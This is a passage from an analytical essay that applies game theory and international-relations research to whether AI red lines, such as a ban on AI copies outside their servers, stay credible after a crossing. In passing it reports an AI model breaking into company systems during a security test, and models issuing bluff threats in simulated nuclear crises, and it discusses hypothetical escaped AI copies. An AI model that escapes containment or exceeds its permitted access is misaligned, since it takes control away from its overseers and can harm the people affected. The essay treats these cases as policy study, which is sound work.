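Political scientists disagree about which of these results is closer to how governments think. In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer (1996) studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argues that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character because they dislike it, but attribute backing down to the circumstances of that crisis, so they don't expect it to happen again. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for firmness but not for weakness. In the example, a developer who thought this way would attribute every silence to the circumstances and would not expect another.

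Leaders still often fear for their reputations. In a 2013 article quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013), Mercer wrote that US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake in Korea. Mercer thought such worries were often mistaken.

Daryl Press argues that whether leaders believe a threat depends on whether the issuer has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. His paper *What causes credibility?* (2001) uses American and British archives to examine how officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, but its credibility grew. *The Credibility of Power* (2004) reaches a similar conclusion about the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, then dismissed them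 once it favoured Germany. Press developed the argument in a 2005 book, *Calculating Credibility*.

If Press is right, the mistake in the example is to treat firmness as a fixed trait. The developer should consider what the issuer can do now and how much it cares now, and can mostly ignore what happened last time. This view has been influential. *Selling Schelling Short* recounts how critics used it against President Obama's threats over Syria's chemical weapons in 2013.

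*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) objected that the sceptics were wrong to look for reputation in what leaders say during a crisis. Leaders concentrate then on new information, such as troop movements. They may have no reason to mention the other side's past conduct, because it has already shaped their view of how much that side cares. Past conduct is also one way to find out what a country's interests are, which undermines the contrast between reputation and interests. *Fighting for Credibility* similarly objects that the sceptics avoid the question of how adversaries learn about power and interests.

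Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give the example of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister had concluded from British conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colony. He reasoned this before the invasion, so a study of only the weeks after it would find no direct sign of his reasoning. Britain's reputation influenced Argentina's decision, but it misled those who relied on it, because Britain did fight.

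To test their view, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used records of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to open fighting. For each year, they looked at whether one country started a dispute with another. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and gave that episode less and less weight over ten years.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in the previous ten years. This estimate adjusts for power, alliances, distance and how often the country got into disputes, among other factors. A country that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to be challenged, and without adjusting for this, the ratio was above two and a half.

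The effect weakened as the new situation became less like the old one. Backing down made a challenge from a country other than the original opponent about 60 percent more likely. A country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, one that was not statistically significant.

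These are correlations. A country may yield because it is growing weaker in ways the data don't measure, and then be challenged because of that weakness rather than because it yielded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the correlation when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time. That comparison rules out lasting differences between pairs as the explanation, but not a recent decline. Militarised disputes are also rare between most pairs of countries, so a doubled risk can still be small.

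A sceptic replied in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that America's record of compelling other states does not support the idea that it must intervene in one country to coerce another. Both sides could be partly right, because Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured whether challenges begin, and a reputation may matter more then than when one government is trying to force another to reverse course.

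In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) called the recent books an important step towards consensus that reputation matters under some conditions. One of the three had co-written the 2015 study, so their assessment was not neutral. They also said that researchers still could not fully explain how observers draw conclusions from past conduct.

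That gap corresponds to the number that changed the result in the example, which was how often the developer thought a firm issuer would have responded to that crossing (90 percent of the time or 30 percent). Even officials of the same government may judge differently. *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with more than 250 US national security officials in which diplomats reasoned from reputation and military officials from available capabilities.

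### Which result fits AI

Rapid change is a reason to expect the milder result. A government that ignores an AI system that copies itself today may be led by another party in two years, when the system may be able to do much more damage. If credibility depends on a government's power and interests, its threat could become more believable as the danger grows, even though it did not act earlier.

A record of unfulfilled threats can mislead an opponent when circumstances change. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats, against 34 by Anthropic's Claude, and consistently failed to back them with matching action. Opposing models learned to discount its threats, although these produced de-escalation about as often as Claude's did (27 percent against 29 percent). In scenarios with a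 deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated aggressively and beat Claude in all three of their games. These were games between language models, so they are weak evidence about what a company or government would do.

Other features of AI make the harsher result more likely. Most issuers are new and have little track record. If the developer in the example had begun 90 percent sure that the issuer was firm, one silence that was hard to excuse would have lowered that to 50 percent, and the threat would still have worked. If the developer starts at 50 percent, the same silence is enough to make the threat fail.

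Similar crossings can also follow one another within months, before the issuer or the stakes have changed much. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. These incidents closely resemble one another, whether or not they crossed any particular line. The results on territorial disputes suggest that failing to respond would do the most harm in cases like these.

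A good excuse for not responding keeps a threat credible only if the excuse won't apply next time. In the example, the excuse was a war, which had ended by the next crossing. Had it been a permanent gap in the law, a firm issuer would again have responded only 30 percent of the time. The chance of a response would then be about 19 percent and the expected penalty 7.5, so the developer would gain by crossing. The developer would still think the issuer fairly likely to be firm, but even a firm issuer would usually be unable to respond.

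Many of the excuses for not enforcing an AI red line are likely to recur. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the researchers interviewed were divided on whether red lines would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. A government with a concrete line may therefore face many crossings that look harmless, each with a plausible reason not to act against the developer.

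The developer's gain from crossing may change too. When the issuer had a good excuse for not responding, the expected penalty for crossing again was 18. If competition raised the developer's gain from 10 to 20, the threat would no longer deter it, even though the issuer had kept most of its credibility.

If an AI red line is crossed without a response, the same issuer's threats against similar crossings in the near future are therefore likely to be much less credible. The lack of response is much weaker evidence of how a different government would respond to a far more dangerous system, but a developer may well treat it as evidence about both, as Argentina did with Suez.

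### What can restore a threat

The most direct remedy is to respond to the next crossing. In the example, a weak issuer responds only 10 percent of the time, so one response multiplies the odds that the issuer is firm by nine. This raises the probability of firmness from 10 percent back to the original 50. A response that even a weak issuer would have made, such as a small fine for a company with no political allies, would be much weaker evidence of firmness.

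Leaders have used force for this purpose. When Cambodia seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, in 1975, President Ford responded aggressively, partly to show resolve after Vietnam, according to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) reports a former official's suggestion that the American attack on Iran in 2026 had a similar motive. President Trump had said he would back Iranian protesters, and people were upset when nothing followed.

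The same article describes research by Joshua Schwartz, who thinks reputation matters but warns that fighting for it can backfire. A war can leave the public and its leaders unwilling to fight again, and adversaries notice. Schwartz found this more likely when the war brings heavy losses, involves few direct security interests, aims at regime change, or ends in defeat. A government that imposed a chip ban mainly to look tough could face a similar problem. If customers lost services and investors lost money over a copy that had harmed nobody, companies might conclude that the government would not dare to impose a second ban.

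#### A new issuer

Someone else could make the threat instead. If developers gave a new regulator the original 50 percent chance of being firm, the threat would work again. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader did not erase a country's reputation. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that a reputation attaches more to the state or to the leader depending on which has more influence over the decision. Replacing a minister would therefore help little if the cabinet had blocked the chip ban and would also decide on the next one. Developers would have more reason to judge an independent authority afresh if it could impose the ban itself.

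A new issuer can deter developers even if they carry over some of their doubts about the old one. If they put the chance that the new issuer is firm at 30 percent, halfway between the old issuer's 10 percent and the original 50, the chance of a response is 34 percent. The expected penalty is then 13.6, which is enough to deter them.

#### A legal duty

A legal duty to respond can make a threat work even if nobody thinks better of the issuer. After the silence that was hard to excuse, the developer thinks the issuer is 90 percent likely to be weak. If the law made weak issuers respond about 18 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the expected cost of crossing the line would just exceed the gain. If they responded half the time, the expected cost would be 21.6, slightly more than before the failure.

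*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to crush them. It could persuade them that it would not want to, or it could change its own choices so that it would have less reason to do so or be unable to. The same distinction applies to threats. A minister who promises to be tougher next time is relying on persuasion, whereas an automatic chip ban changes the government's choices.

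An automatic ban still depends on an independent laboratory to confirm that a red line was crossed. If officials had to confirm it themselves, an official who wanted to avoid a ban could decline to do so.

The law also has to cover the conduct. Soares reported that the European Union considers its AI rules sufficient, while legal experts question how far its powers extend when AI systems escape from tests. The procedures for bringing cases are also new. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft of the rules that the EU's AI regulator would follow.

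#### A visible means of enforcement

If an issuer stayed silent because it had no way to respond, it needs to acquire the means and show developers that it has them. A new law or a new minister will not help much. For the chip ban, the means could be a register of where large chip clusters are, inspectors with the right to enter them, and an agreement with chipmakers to stop deliveries within days. The governments could rehearse the procedure in public. This remedy follows most directly from Press's work, since German leaders in the 1930s changed their view of Allied threats when the military balance changed.

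The same means can also make companies that comply fear a cutoff. If the new system raised the chance of a cutoff to 60 percent after a crossing, but also to 40 percent for companies that complied, crossing would add only 8 to a company's expected loss, which is less than the gain of 10. Requiring a court to confirm the crossing before any cutoff would lower the risk to companies that comply, but the court would have to act quickly enough to keep the threat believable.

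## The red line as a shared stopping point

A red line can restrain companies even when nobody has threatened them, if each company expects the others to stop there.

To illustrate how people find such a place, Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. The husband can't just work out where his wife would like to go, because each is trying to go where the other will go. They will probably meet if one spot in the store is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. That spot is a focal point, and it works even if it is a long walk for one of them.

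### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling gave puzzles of this kind to a sample of people that he admitted was unscientific. They could not communicate with each other, and they succeeded only if their answers matched.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
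| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Choose a place to meet in New York City | Grand Central Station | More than half |
| Choose a time to meet there | Noon | Nearly everyone |

Two people who tick squares at random match once in 16 tries on average. Two of these respondents would have matched on the upper left square alone about a third of the time. The New York result may be partly due to the sample living in New Haven, Connecticut, which has trains to Grand Central.

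A focal point usually has to be the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

People often chose the same answer even when they preferred different ones. In one puzzle, a match on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and a match on tails paid the reverse. If everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have won anything. But 16 of the 22 players who stood to win more from heads chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who stood to win more from tails. If players from the two groups were paired at random, they would match 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses.

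In another puzzle, players acted as two opposing commanders, each choosing a line for their troops to occupy. If the lines overlapped, or left much ground empty between them, the armies would clash. About three-fifths of the players on each side chose the river. Among those who did not, only one of 56 possible pairings produced a match.

### When the parties want different lines

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported controlled tests of these ideas in 1994, and many more tests have followed. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) concludes from this research that people find focal points easily when every matching choice pays everyone the same.

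A ten-cent difference in payoffs can be enough to stop people from coordinating on a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between two options labelled X and Y. When any match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, so two random players would match 64 percent of the time. When a match on X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and a match on Y paid the reverse, only 52 percent chose X. The expected matching rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from tossing coins.

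Matching was worse because the players whom X favoured tended to avoid X, while the others tended to choose it. When the larger payment was $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose their own favourite, and the matching rate was 46 or 47 percent. Isoni and colleagues describe a later experiment in which tripling all the payments did not improve the matching rate.

Focal points have worked better in other experiments. In a 2013 experiment, two players claimed discs lying on a grid, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. The obvious rule was for each player to take the disc nearer to their own base. When the players had no conflict of interest, they obtained 84 percent of the available money on average. When one disc was worth 6 and the other 5, they still obtained 65 percent, compared with 49 percent when the layout gave them no clue. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the clue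 made almost no difference.

Disagreement over which line to choose hinders coordination more than an unequal result does. Isoni and colleagues tested this with a game in which the same player got the larger payoff wherever the two met, so neither had a reason to hold out for the other place. These pairs agreed more often than pairs who wanted different places, but less often than pairs with equal payoffs. A containment rule that burdens a small AI company more than a large one could therefore still be a focal point, as long as the small company sees no other rule that would suit it better.

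Schelling thought the same clues would influence people who could talk. An experiment that gave pairs 90 seconds to exchange offers supports him only in part. The players first made sure that no money went to waste, then tried to share it equally, and used the position of the discs only to settle what remained. AI companies and governments can talk for much longer, but if these results carry over to them, a line's conspicuousness will mostly matter when the parties are choosing between lines they already find about equally acceptable. It won't persuade a company to accept a line that is much worse for it than another.

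### Why limits are usually differences of kind

Armies that cannot negotiate can still limit their wars. In the Second World War, the powers fighting in Europe refrained from using poison gas on each other's troops. Schelling considered this a largely tacit agreement and asked what other rule they could have reached without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have made more sense. But a total ban is easier to agree on without talking because it is unambiguous. If some gas is allowed, each side has to guess how much, where and in what circumstances, and if an army guesses wrong, no limit may survive.

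The Korean War had several limits of this sort. The United States used no atomic weapons, and a limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to settle without talks. The northern border followed a river, and the fighting stabilised near the thirty-eighth parallel, which had no military value but appeared on everyone's map. In Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but no troops. Schelling thought it could have added air support and the other side would still have recognised a limit, but if it had sent a few ground troops, the other side could not have told how many more might follow.

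A difference of degree makes a poor limit because nothing separates one point from the next. Schelling put the case for an otherwise arbitrary stopping point as "If not here, where?" If a negotiator who has demanded 60 percent of something retreats to 50, the other side can believe that this is the last concession, because an equal split is an obvious place to stop. If the negotiator retreats to 49, the other side will wait for 48.

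A number can stand out if it is simple enough, as the equal split shows. When governments had to share the cost of a relief agency in the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1 percent of each country's national product. The United States had wanted that formula, which helped.

A stopping point that stands out may also be unfair to one side. The army on the poorer side of the river must accept the river as the boundary or fight, and it cannot propose a fairer line that the enemy would recognise.

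### What the coordinating job requires

A red line works as a stopping point only if it is conspicuous, the parties interpret it the same way, and each believes the others will stop there. No one needs to make threats if each party would rather stop with the others than go on.

Suppose containment is worth 10 to each AI company if they all install it, because customers trust agents more and accidents are rarer. A company that installs it alone gets 0, since it bears the cost and loses business. A company that goes without gets 6, whatever its rivals do. Let r be the probability that all of the rivals stop at the line. Stopping is then worth 10 × r on average, so the company stops if

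10 × r > 6,

or in other words if it is more than 60 percent confident in its rivals. A company that is only 50 percent confident will go on, although it would prefer that everyone stopped. A conspicuous line can close that gap without changing any of the payoffs, just by making each company surer of the rest.

The number of companies makes a large difference. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 90 percent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is 66 percent, which is enough for the company to stop too. With a fifth rival, the chance falls to 59 percent and the company keeps going.

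Now suppose a company that ignores the line while everyone else respects it wins its rivals' customers and gets 12 instead of 6. It will then go on even if it is certain the others will stop, because 12 is more than 10. The others reason the same way, so they all get 6 when they could have had 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Making the line clearer does not solve it, because the companies already know where to stop and don't want to. They need a penalty for going on or an extra reward for stopping.

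### Three candidate lines for AI

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. A model trained with slightly more compute than a limit allows is hardly more dangerous than one trained with slightly less. The hope is that a limit set at a round number will stand out anyway.

Schelling's money puzzle suggests that people can agree on choosing a round number without agreeing on which one. Of the 41 people, 38 named a power of ten, but no more than 12 named the same one. Compute limits have the same problem. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted caps training at 10^24 operations, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and a California law of 2025 applies to developers of models above 10^26. A company looking for the obvious limit would find three candidates, although only the treaty's number is a stopping point.

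Someone may have to choose the red line for everybody. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players had to pick the same letter out of five, and each letter paid them different amounts. One player proposed R, the best letter for that player, just before the organiser cut off communication. Most players on both sides then chose R, since it was the only suggestion both had heard. In a dispute over lost money, all 15 players followed a mediator's suggestion for dividing it. A group of scientists or a standards body could do the same for compute by publishing one threshold before anyone else does, even without the power to enforce it.

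Human control over nuclear launch is a stronger candidate. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The line marks a difference in kind, since either a person or a machine makes the decision, and few leaders would want to hand it over even if a rival had done so. In the calculation, they would stop even at a very low r, which helps because neither government can inspect the other's command system. A greater danger is that the two governments interpret the line differently. If an officer has three minutes to approve a strike that an AI system recommends, one government might count that as human control while the other considers the approval a formality.

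Self-improvement works badly as a shared stopping point because the steps along the way are small and only the two extremes stand out. One extreme is AI research done without AI, which companies have already moved past. The other is AI research done without people, which a company can stay short of indefinitely by keeping one employee to sign off on the results.

More careful definitions may not help. Schelling asked two people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most split it $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When he added facts such as family size and spending habits, most people split the tax equally. The extra facts were relevant, but they made the proportional split less obvious. He remarked that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can exploit this by finding several definitions for every term. A definition of self-improvement that covers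 synthetic data, automated experiments and AI-written code would be more accurate than a short one, but each added clause gives companies another chance to interpret the definition differently.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The parties to a red line often hope to avoid a real danger, but they may not know where it starts. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied how this uncertainty affects cooperation. They had climate change in mind but did not mention it to their participants, so the results apply to other shared dangers too.

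In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

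When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. The most common contribution was 15 chips, an equal share of 150 and an obvious focal point. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups fell short of it, and 16 of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

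The rules of the game explain the difference. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, whoever buys that chip pays €1 and saves €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of 100 values, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Each member also receives €0.05 for every chip bought, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten members together get €2, so the purchase benefits the group even though the buyer loses money. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

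For a range of width W, a €1 chip is worth buying for oneself if

15 ÷ W + 0.05 > 1,

which means that W has to be below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of that value.

| What players knew about the threshold | What a €1 chip returned to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
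|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completed the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

Cooperation broke down about where the calculations predict. The six groups that fell short in the 145 to 155 range still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss, so that small amount of uncertainty did only some harm, but slightly more was ruinous.

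Knowledge of where dangerous AI abilities begin is much closer to the bottom row than the top. A red line would give everyone a definite number in place of an unknown one, but the players facing a threshold between 100 and 200 already had such a number and fell far short of it. Buying 200 chips would have made them completely safe, and about three in ten proposed it. On average, the players in that version proposed 166 and pledged 158 between them, but bought only 77 because each gained by leaving the cost to others.

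A red line drawn well short of an uncertain danger needs an incentive for each party to stop. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too. A group of governments could similarly sell advanced chips only to countries that respected a limit on training. The threat of losing access to chips would help enforce the line, and would become less necessary as more countries joined.

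In the game, the students' loss depended on the group's total contribution, so one student could make up for another who gave too little. This may not be true of AI developers. If a single developer's system can cause the disaster, the others cannot make up for one that continues, and each has less reason to stop unless it trusts all the others to stop too.

Better measurement could narrow the uncertainty as the danger approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed money over ten rounds to avert a loss. Some groups were first told that the threshold lay anywhere between $0 and $240, then learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132. They contributed more and were less likely to suffer the loss, but not reliably. Narrowing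 the range only to between $84 and $156 did not produce this improvement. If tests of AI systems become precise only when the systems are nearly dangerous, developers may already have spent years watching one another continue development.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In February 2026, two red lines on the use of AI nearly became a shared stopping point for competing companies. The US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

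Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then backed the same two red lines in an open letter. The government was dealing with each company separately, so each had reason to fear that another would give in first. The signatories wanted to show each company where the others stood. Schelling had described a similar need among people planning a revolt whose leaders are easy to remove. They are safe only in large numbers, so they need a signal plain enough that everyone can count on everyone else to act on it.

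The two lines were good candidates for a focal point because there were only two, Anthropic had already named them, and nobody had proposed a competing pair. But the government's position, "any lawful use," was just as conspicuous. It required no new limits, and it let a company say that elected lawmakers should draw the line.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would limit its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said it shared both of Anthropic's red lines, but its contract allowed all lawful uses and relied on existing law, technical safeguards and OpenAI's own staff to keep the military from crossing them. In March, after criticism, OpenAI added wording about the surveillance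 of Americans.

The companies and their employees had thus agreed on which uses to name, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but not on what respecting the lines meant. Anthropic wanted a contract that ruled out both uses even where the law might permit them, while OpenAI accepted a contract that took the law as the limit. The wording made it easier to disagree, since "mass" and "fully" are matters of degree. Two companies can oppose mass surveillance but disagree about how many people's records the military may search, or oppose fully autonomous weapons but disagree about how closely a person must supervise a weapon.

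They also did not coordinate on refusing to sign. Executives could learn from the letter what many of their employees thought, but employees don't sign defence contracts, and Anthropic could not be sure from the letter that OpenAI would turn one down. In one experiment that Isoni and colleagues review, letting one player announce a non-binding choice beforehand raised the rate at which pairs settled on that player's favourite from 19 to 96 percent. The announcement worked because the listener got nothing unless their choices matched. Anthropic's refusal was a similarly clear announcement, but OpenAI did not need to match it. With Anthropic out, a rival willing to sign had more to gain, as in the version of the containment example where continuing alone has a payoff of 12.

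The government's response also made it riskier for a company to stop alone. Anthropic had reason to consider that risk in other decisions too, as it had withdrawn its pledge to pause development that same month. A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have been harder to punish, though the Pentagon might still have found another supplier.

Anthropic sued the government in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related supply-chain designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. A victory for Anthropic would make it easier for a company to hold a red line by itself, but it would not oblige OpenAI or Google to hold the same one.

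## What a first crossing does to a shared stopping point

Suppose the AI companies settle on "no copies outside". No government has threatened them, and for several years each company pays for containment because it expects the others to do the same. Then a copy of one company's system turns up on a server abroad. The other companies have to decide whether to keep stopping at a line that one of them has crossed.

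One argument is that the parties can still stop at a line after it has been crossed, because the line is as easy to find as it was before. The wording hasn't changed, a copy of an AI system is still on one side of it or the other, and no other limit has become more obvious. In 1950, first the North Korean army and then the American-led forces crossed the thirty-eighth parallel, yet a year later the fighting settled close to it.

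The opposing argument is that the companies stopped at the line because nobody had ever crossed it. Now that somebody has, that reason is gone, however clearly the line is worded. Schelling once took this view of nuclear weapons.

### What one nuclear use would destroy

By the late 1950s, nuclear weapons had become small enough for ground troops to use, and some people saw them as just another kind of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling agreed that the physical difference no longer mattered much. He argued that a tradition of not using nuclear weapons set them apart. This tradition was a "jointly recognized expectation" that persisted even when governments declared themselves ready to use them, and he argued that limits in war get their authority from such expectations.

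The main restraint on nuclear weapons in a limited war might therefore disappear the first time anyone used one. A government that used them in one war because they were convenient could not count on both sides to abstain in the next, because the limit would be "substantially discredited for all time".

Schelling thought a single use of nuclear weapons would destroy the shared expectation that neither side would use them. People could still tell a nuclear bomb from an ordinary one, and some restraint might survive. He expected the two sides to start bargaining, through their actions in the war, over new rules for nuclear weapons. If the United States used them to defend Quemoy, a small Taiwan-held island off the Chinese coast, he thought it should worry less about Quemoy than about the precedents it was setting. He also thought a breach could weaken limits that nobody had broken yet, by showing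 that no one could take such rules for granted.

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) was less certain. He asked whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if President Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, or President Nixon in Vietnam, and answered that "we do not know". Another use might have revived the horror of Hiroshima and strengthened the taboo. Or the weapons might have proved effective, and even reduced casualties, and lost their stigma as a result. He thought much might have depended on how carefully the user kept to military targets.

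If he was right, a crossing may damage a taboo most when it does little other harm. A stray AI copy that quietly earned its company money for six months would make the line look pointless. If the copy shut down a hospital network instead, everyone would be reminded why the line existed.

The nuclear tradition also grew stronger with age. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without a nuclear attack, and Schelling took him to mean that the long abstention was an investment worth protecting. One use would have reset the count to zero. Yet the tradition began after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a line can form even after someone has crossed it. The Beijing scientists' AI red lines are less than three years old. A crossing now would break only a short record of restraint, but that record would also give the parties little to rely on afterward.

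### How far confidence falls

Whether the parties return to the line depends on how much a crossing reduces their confidence in one another. The containment example shows this with a single rival and smaller payoffs. A company that holds back gets 5 if its rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, while a company that crosses gets 3 either way. As before, the company will hold back only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will too.

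| Confidence in the rival | Average payoff from holding back | Payoff from crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, before any crossing | 4.5 | 3 | Hold back |
| 70%, after a crossing that does mild damage | 3.5 | 3 | Hold back |
| 50%, after a crossing that does severe damage | 2.5 | 3 | Cross |

Each of the two opposing arguments is right for some crossings. A single crossing ends the restraint if it lowers confidence from 90 percent to 50. If confidence falls only to 70, the restraint survives, but another fall of the same size would end it.

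The company also has to consider what its rival thinks. It may be 70 percent confident that the rival won't cross, but suspect that the rival is only 50 percent confident about the company. A rival that unsure will cross, so the company should cross too, although both would be better off if neither did. Reassuring each other quickly and in public therefore helps.

Two rival companies may be able to rebuild restraint after it has collapsed. When both are crossing the line, each gets a payoff of 3 per round. One could give up its 3 for a round by holding back alone, to show that it wants to return to the line. If the other follows, each gains an extra 2 in every later round. With ten rounds left, the gain is 20, so the attempt is worthwhile if the rival is more than 15 percent likely to follow. With only two rounds left, the gain is 4, and the rival must be more than 75 percent likely to follow.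 A conspicuous line helps because the rival has to recognise what the company is returning to.

### When one crossing sets off others

With more parties, a crossing can start a chain reaction. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others had joined. Ten AI developers could have similar thresholds. The first would cross a red line even if nobody else had, the second once one other had, and so on up to the tenth, which would wait for nine. The first crossing would prompt the second, and eventually all ten would have crossed.

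If the second developer's number is 2 instead of 1, the first developer still crosses, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to cross. An observer would probably call the first group a reckless industry and the second a responsible industry with one rogue member, though the groups differ by a single number. Granovetter imagined newspapers drawing the same false contrast between two nearly identical crowds.

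Chain reactions of this kind break easily. Granovetter considered a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. About half of those crowds would produce no rioters or only one, because they would lack someone needed early in the chain. The restraint of the second group of developers is fragile too. If one more of them crosses by accident, that makes two, and the other eight follow.

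Nobody can observe these numbers directly, and developers may not know their own until a rival crosses the line. It is therefore hard to tell from the first crossing alone whether others will follow.

### What the other parties notice

A developer may care more about some crossings than others. Granovetter allowed for this by giving a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. If one of the developers waiting for two crossings counts a crossing by the market leader as two, it will cross once the leader does, and everyone else will follow. A crossing by a small laboratory that few people take seriously might move nobody. Extra influence doesn't always lead everyone to follow. In Granovetter's simulations of a crowd that would otherwise have had one rioter, friendships seldom raised the number above five or ten.

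Other developers also have to believe that a crossing has happened before they follow. A secret crossing leads no one else to cross, but a false rumour that two developers have crossed could lead all the rest to do so.

A crosser's account of its conduct can affect how much confidence the others lose. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China, and the unwritten rule was that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Schelling said in his lecture that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down briefly on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This was barely compliance, but the pilots were still acting as if the rule mattered.

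An AI company that hides its stray copy, or calls it an accident, similarly gives its rivals some reason to think it still accepts the line. One that claims an emergency exception accepts the line in ordinary cases, though its rivals may wonder how often it will claim one. If it says it had the right to make the copy, they should expect more copies. In the confidence model, an excuse might leave the rivals' confidence at 70 percent, while claiming the right might leave it at 50.

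Words alone may weaken a shared stopping point less than a crossing does. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, told the National Security Council in 1953 that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false and that the United States should break it down. The taboo on using nuclear weapons outlived his campaign. Schelling thought Quemoy might have looked to Dulles like a superb chance to end the taboo by using small nuclear weapons against an invading force with no civilians nearby, but China did not invade.

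If the old line fails, the parties may find another one nearby. After a nuclear attack this would be hard, because any limit short of a total ban would be a matter of degree. Schelling thought a limit is stronger when neither side knows what would replace it. Limits on training compute have an obvious replacement, since companies that pass 10^24 operations can agree on 10^25 instead. That makes the first crossing less disastrous, but it gives each company less reason to fear it.

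### Research on broken norms

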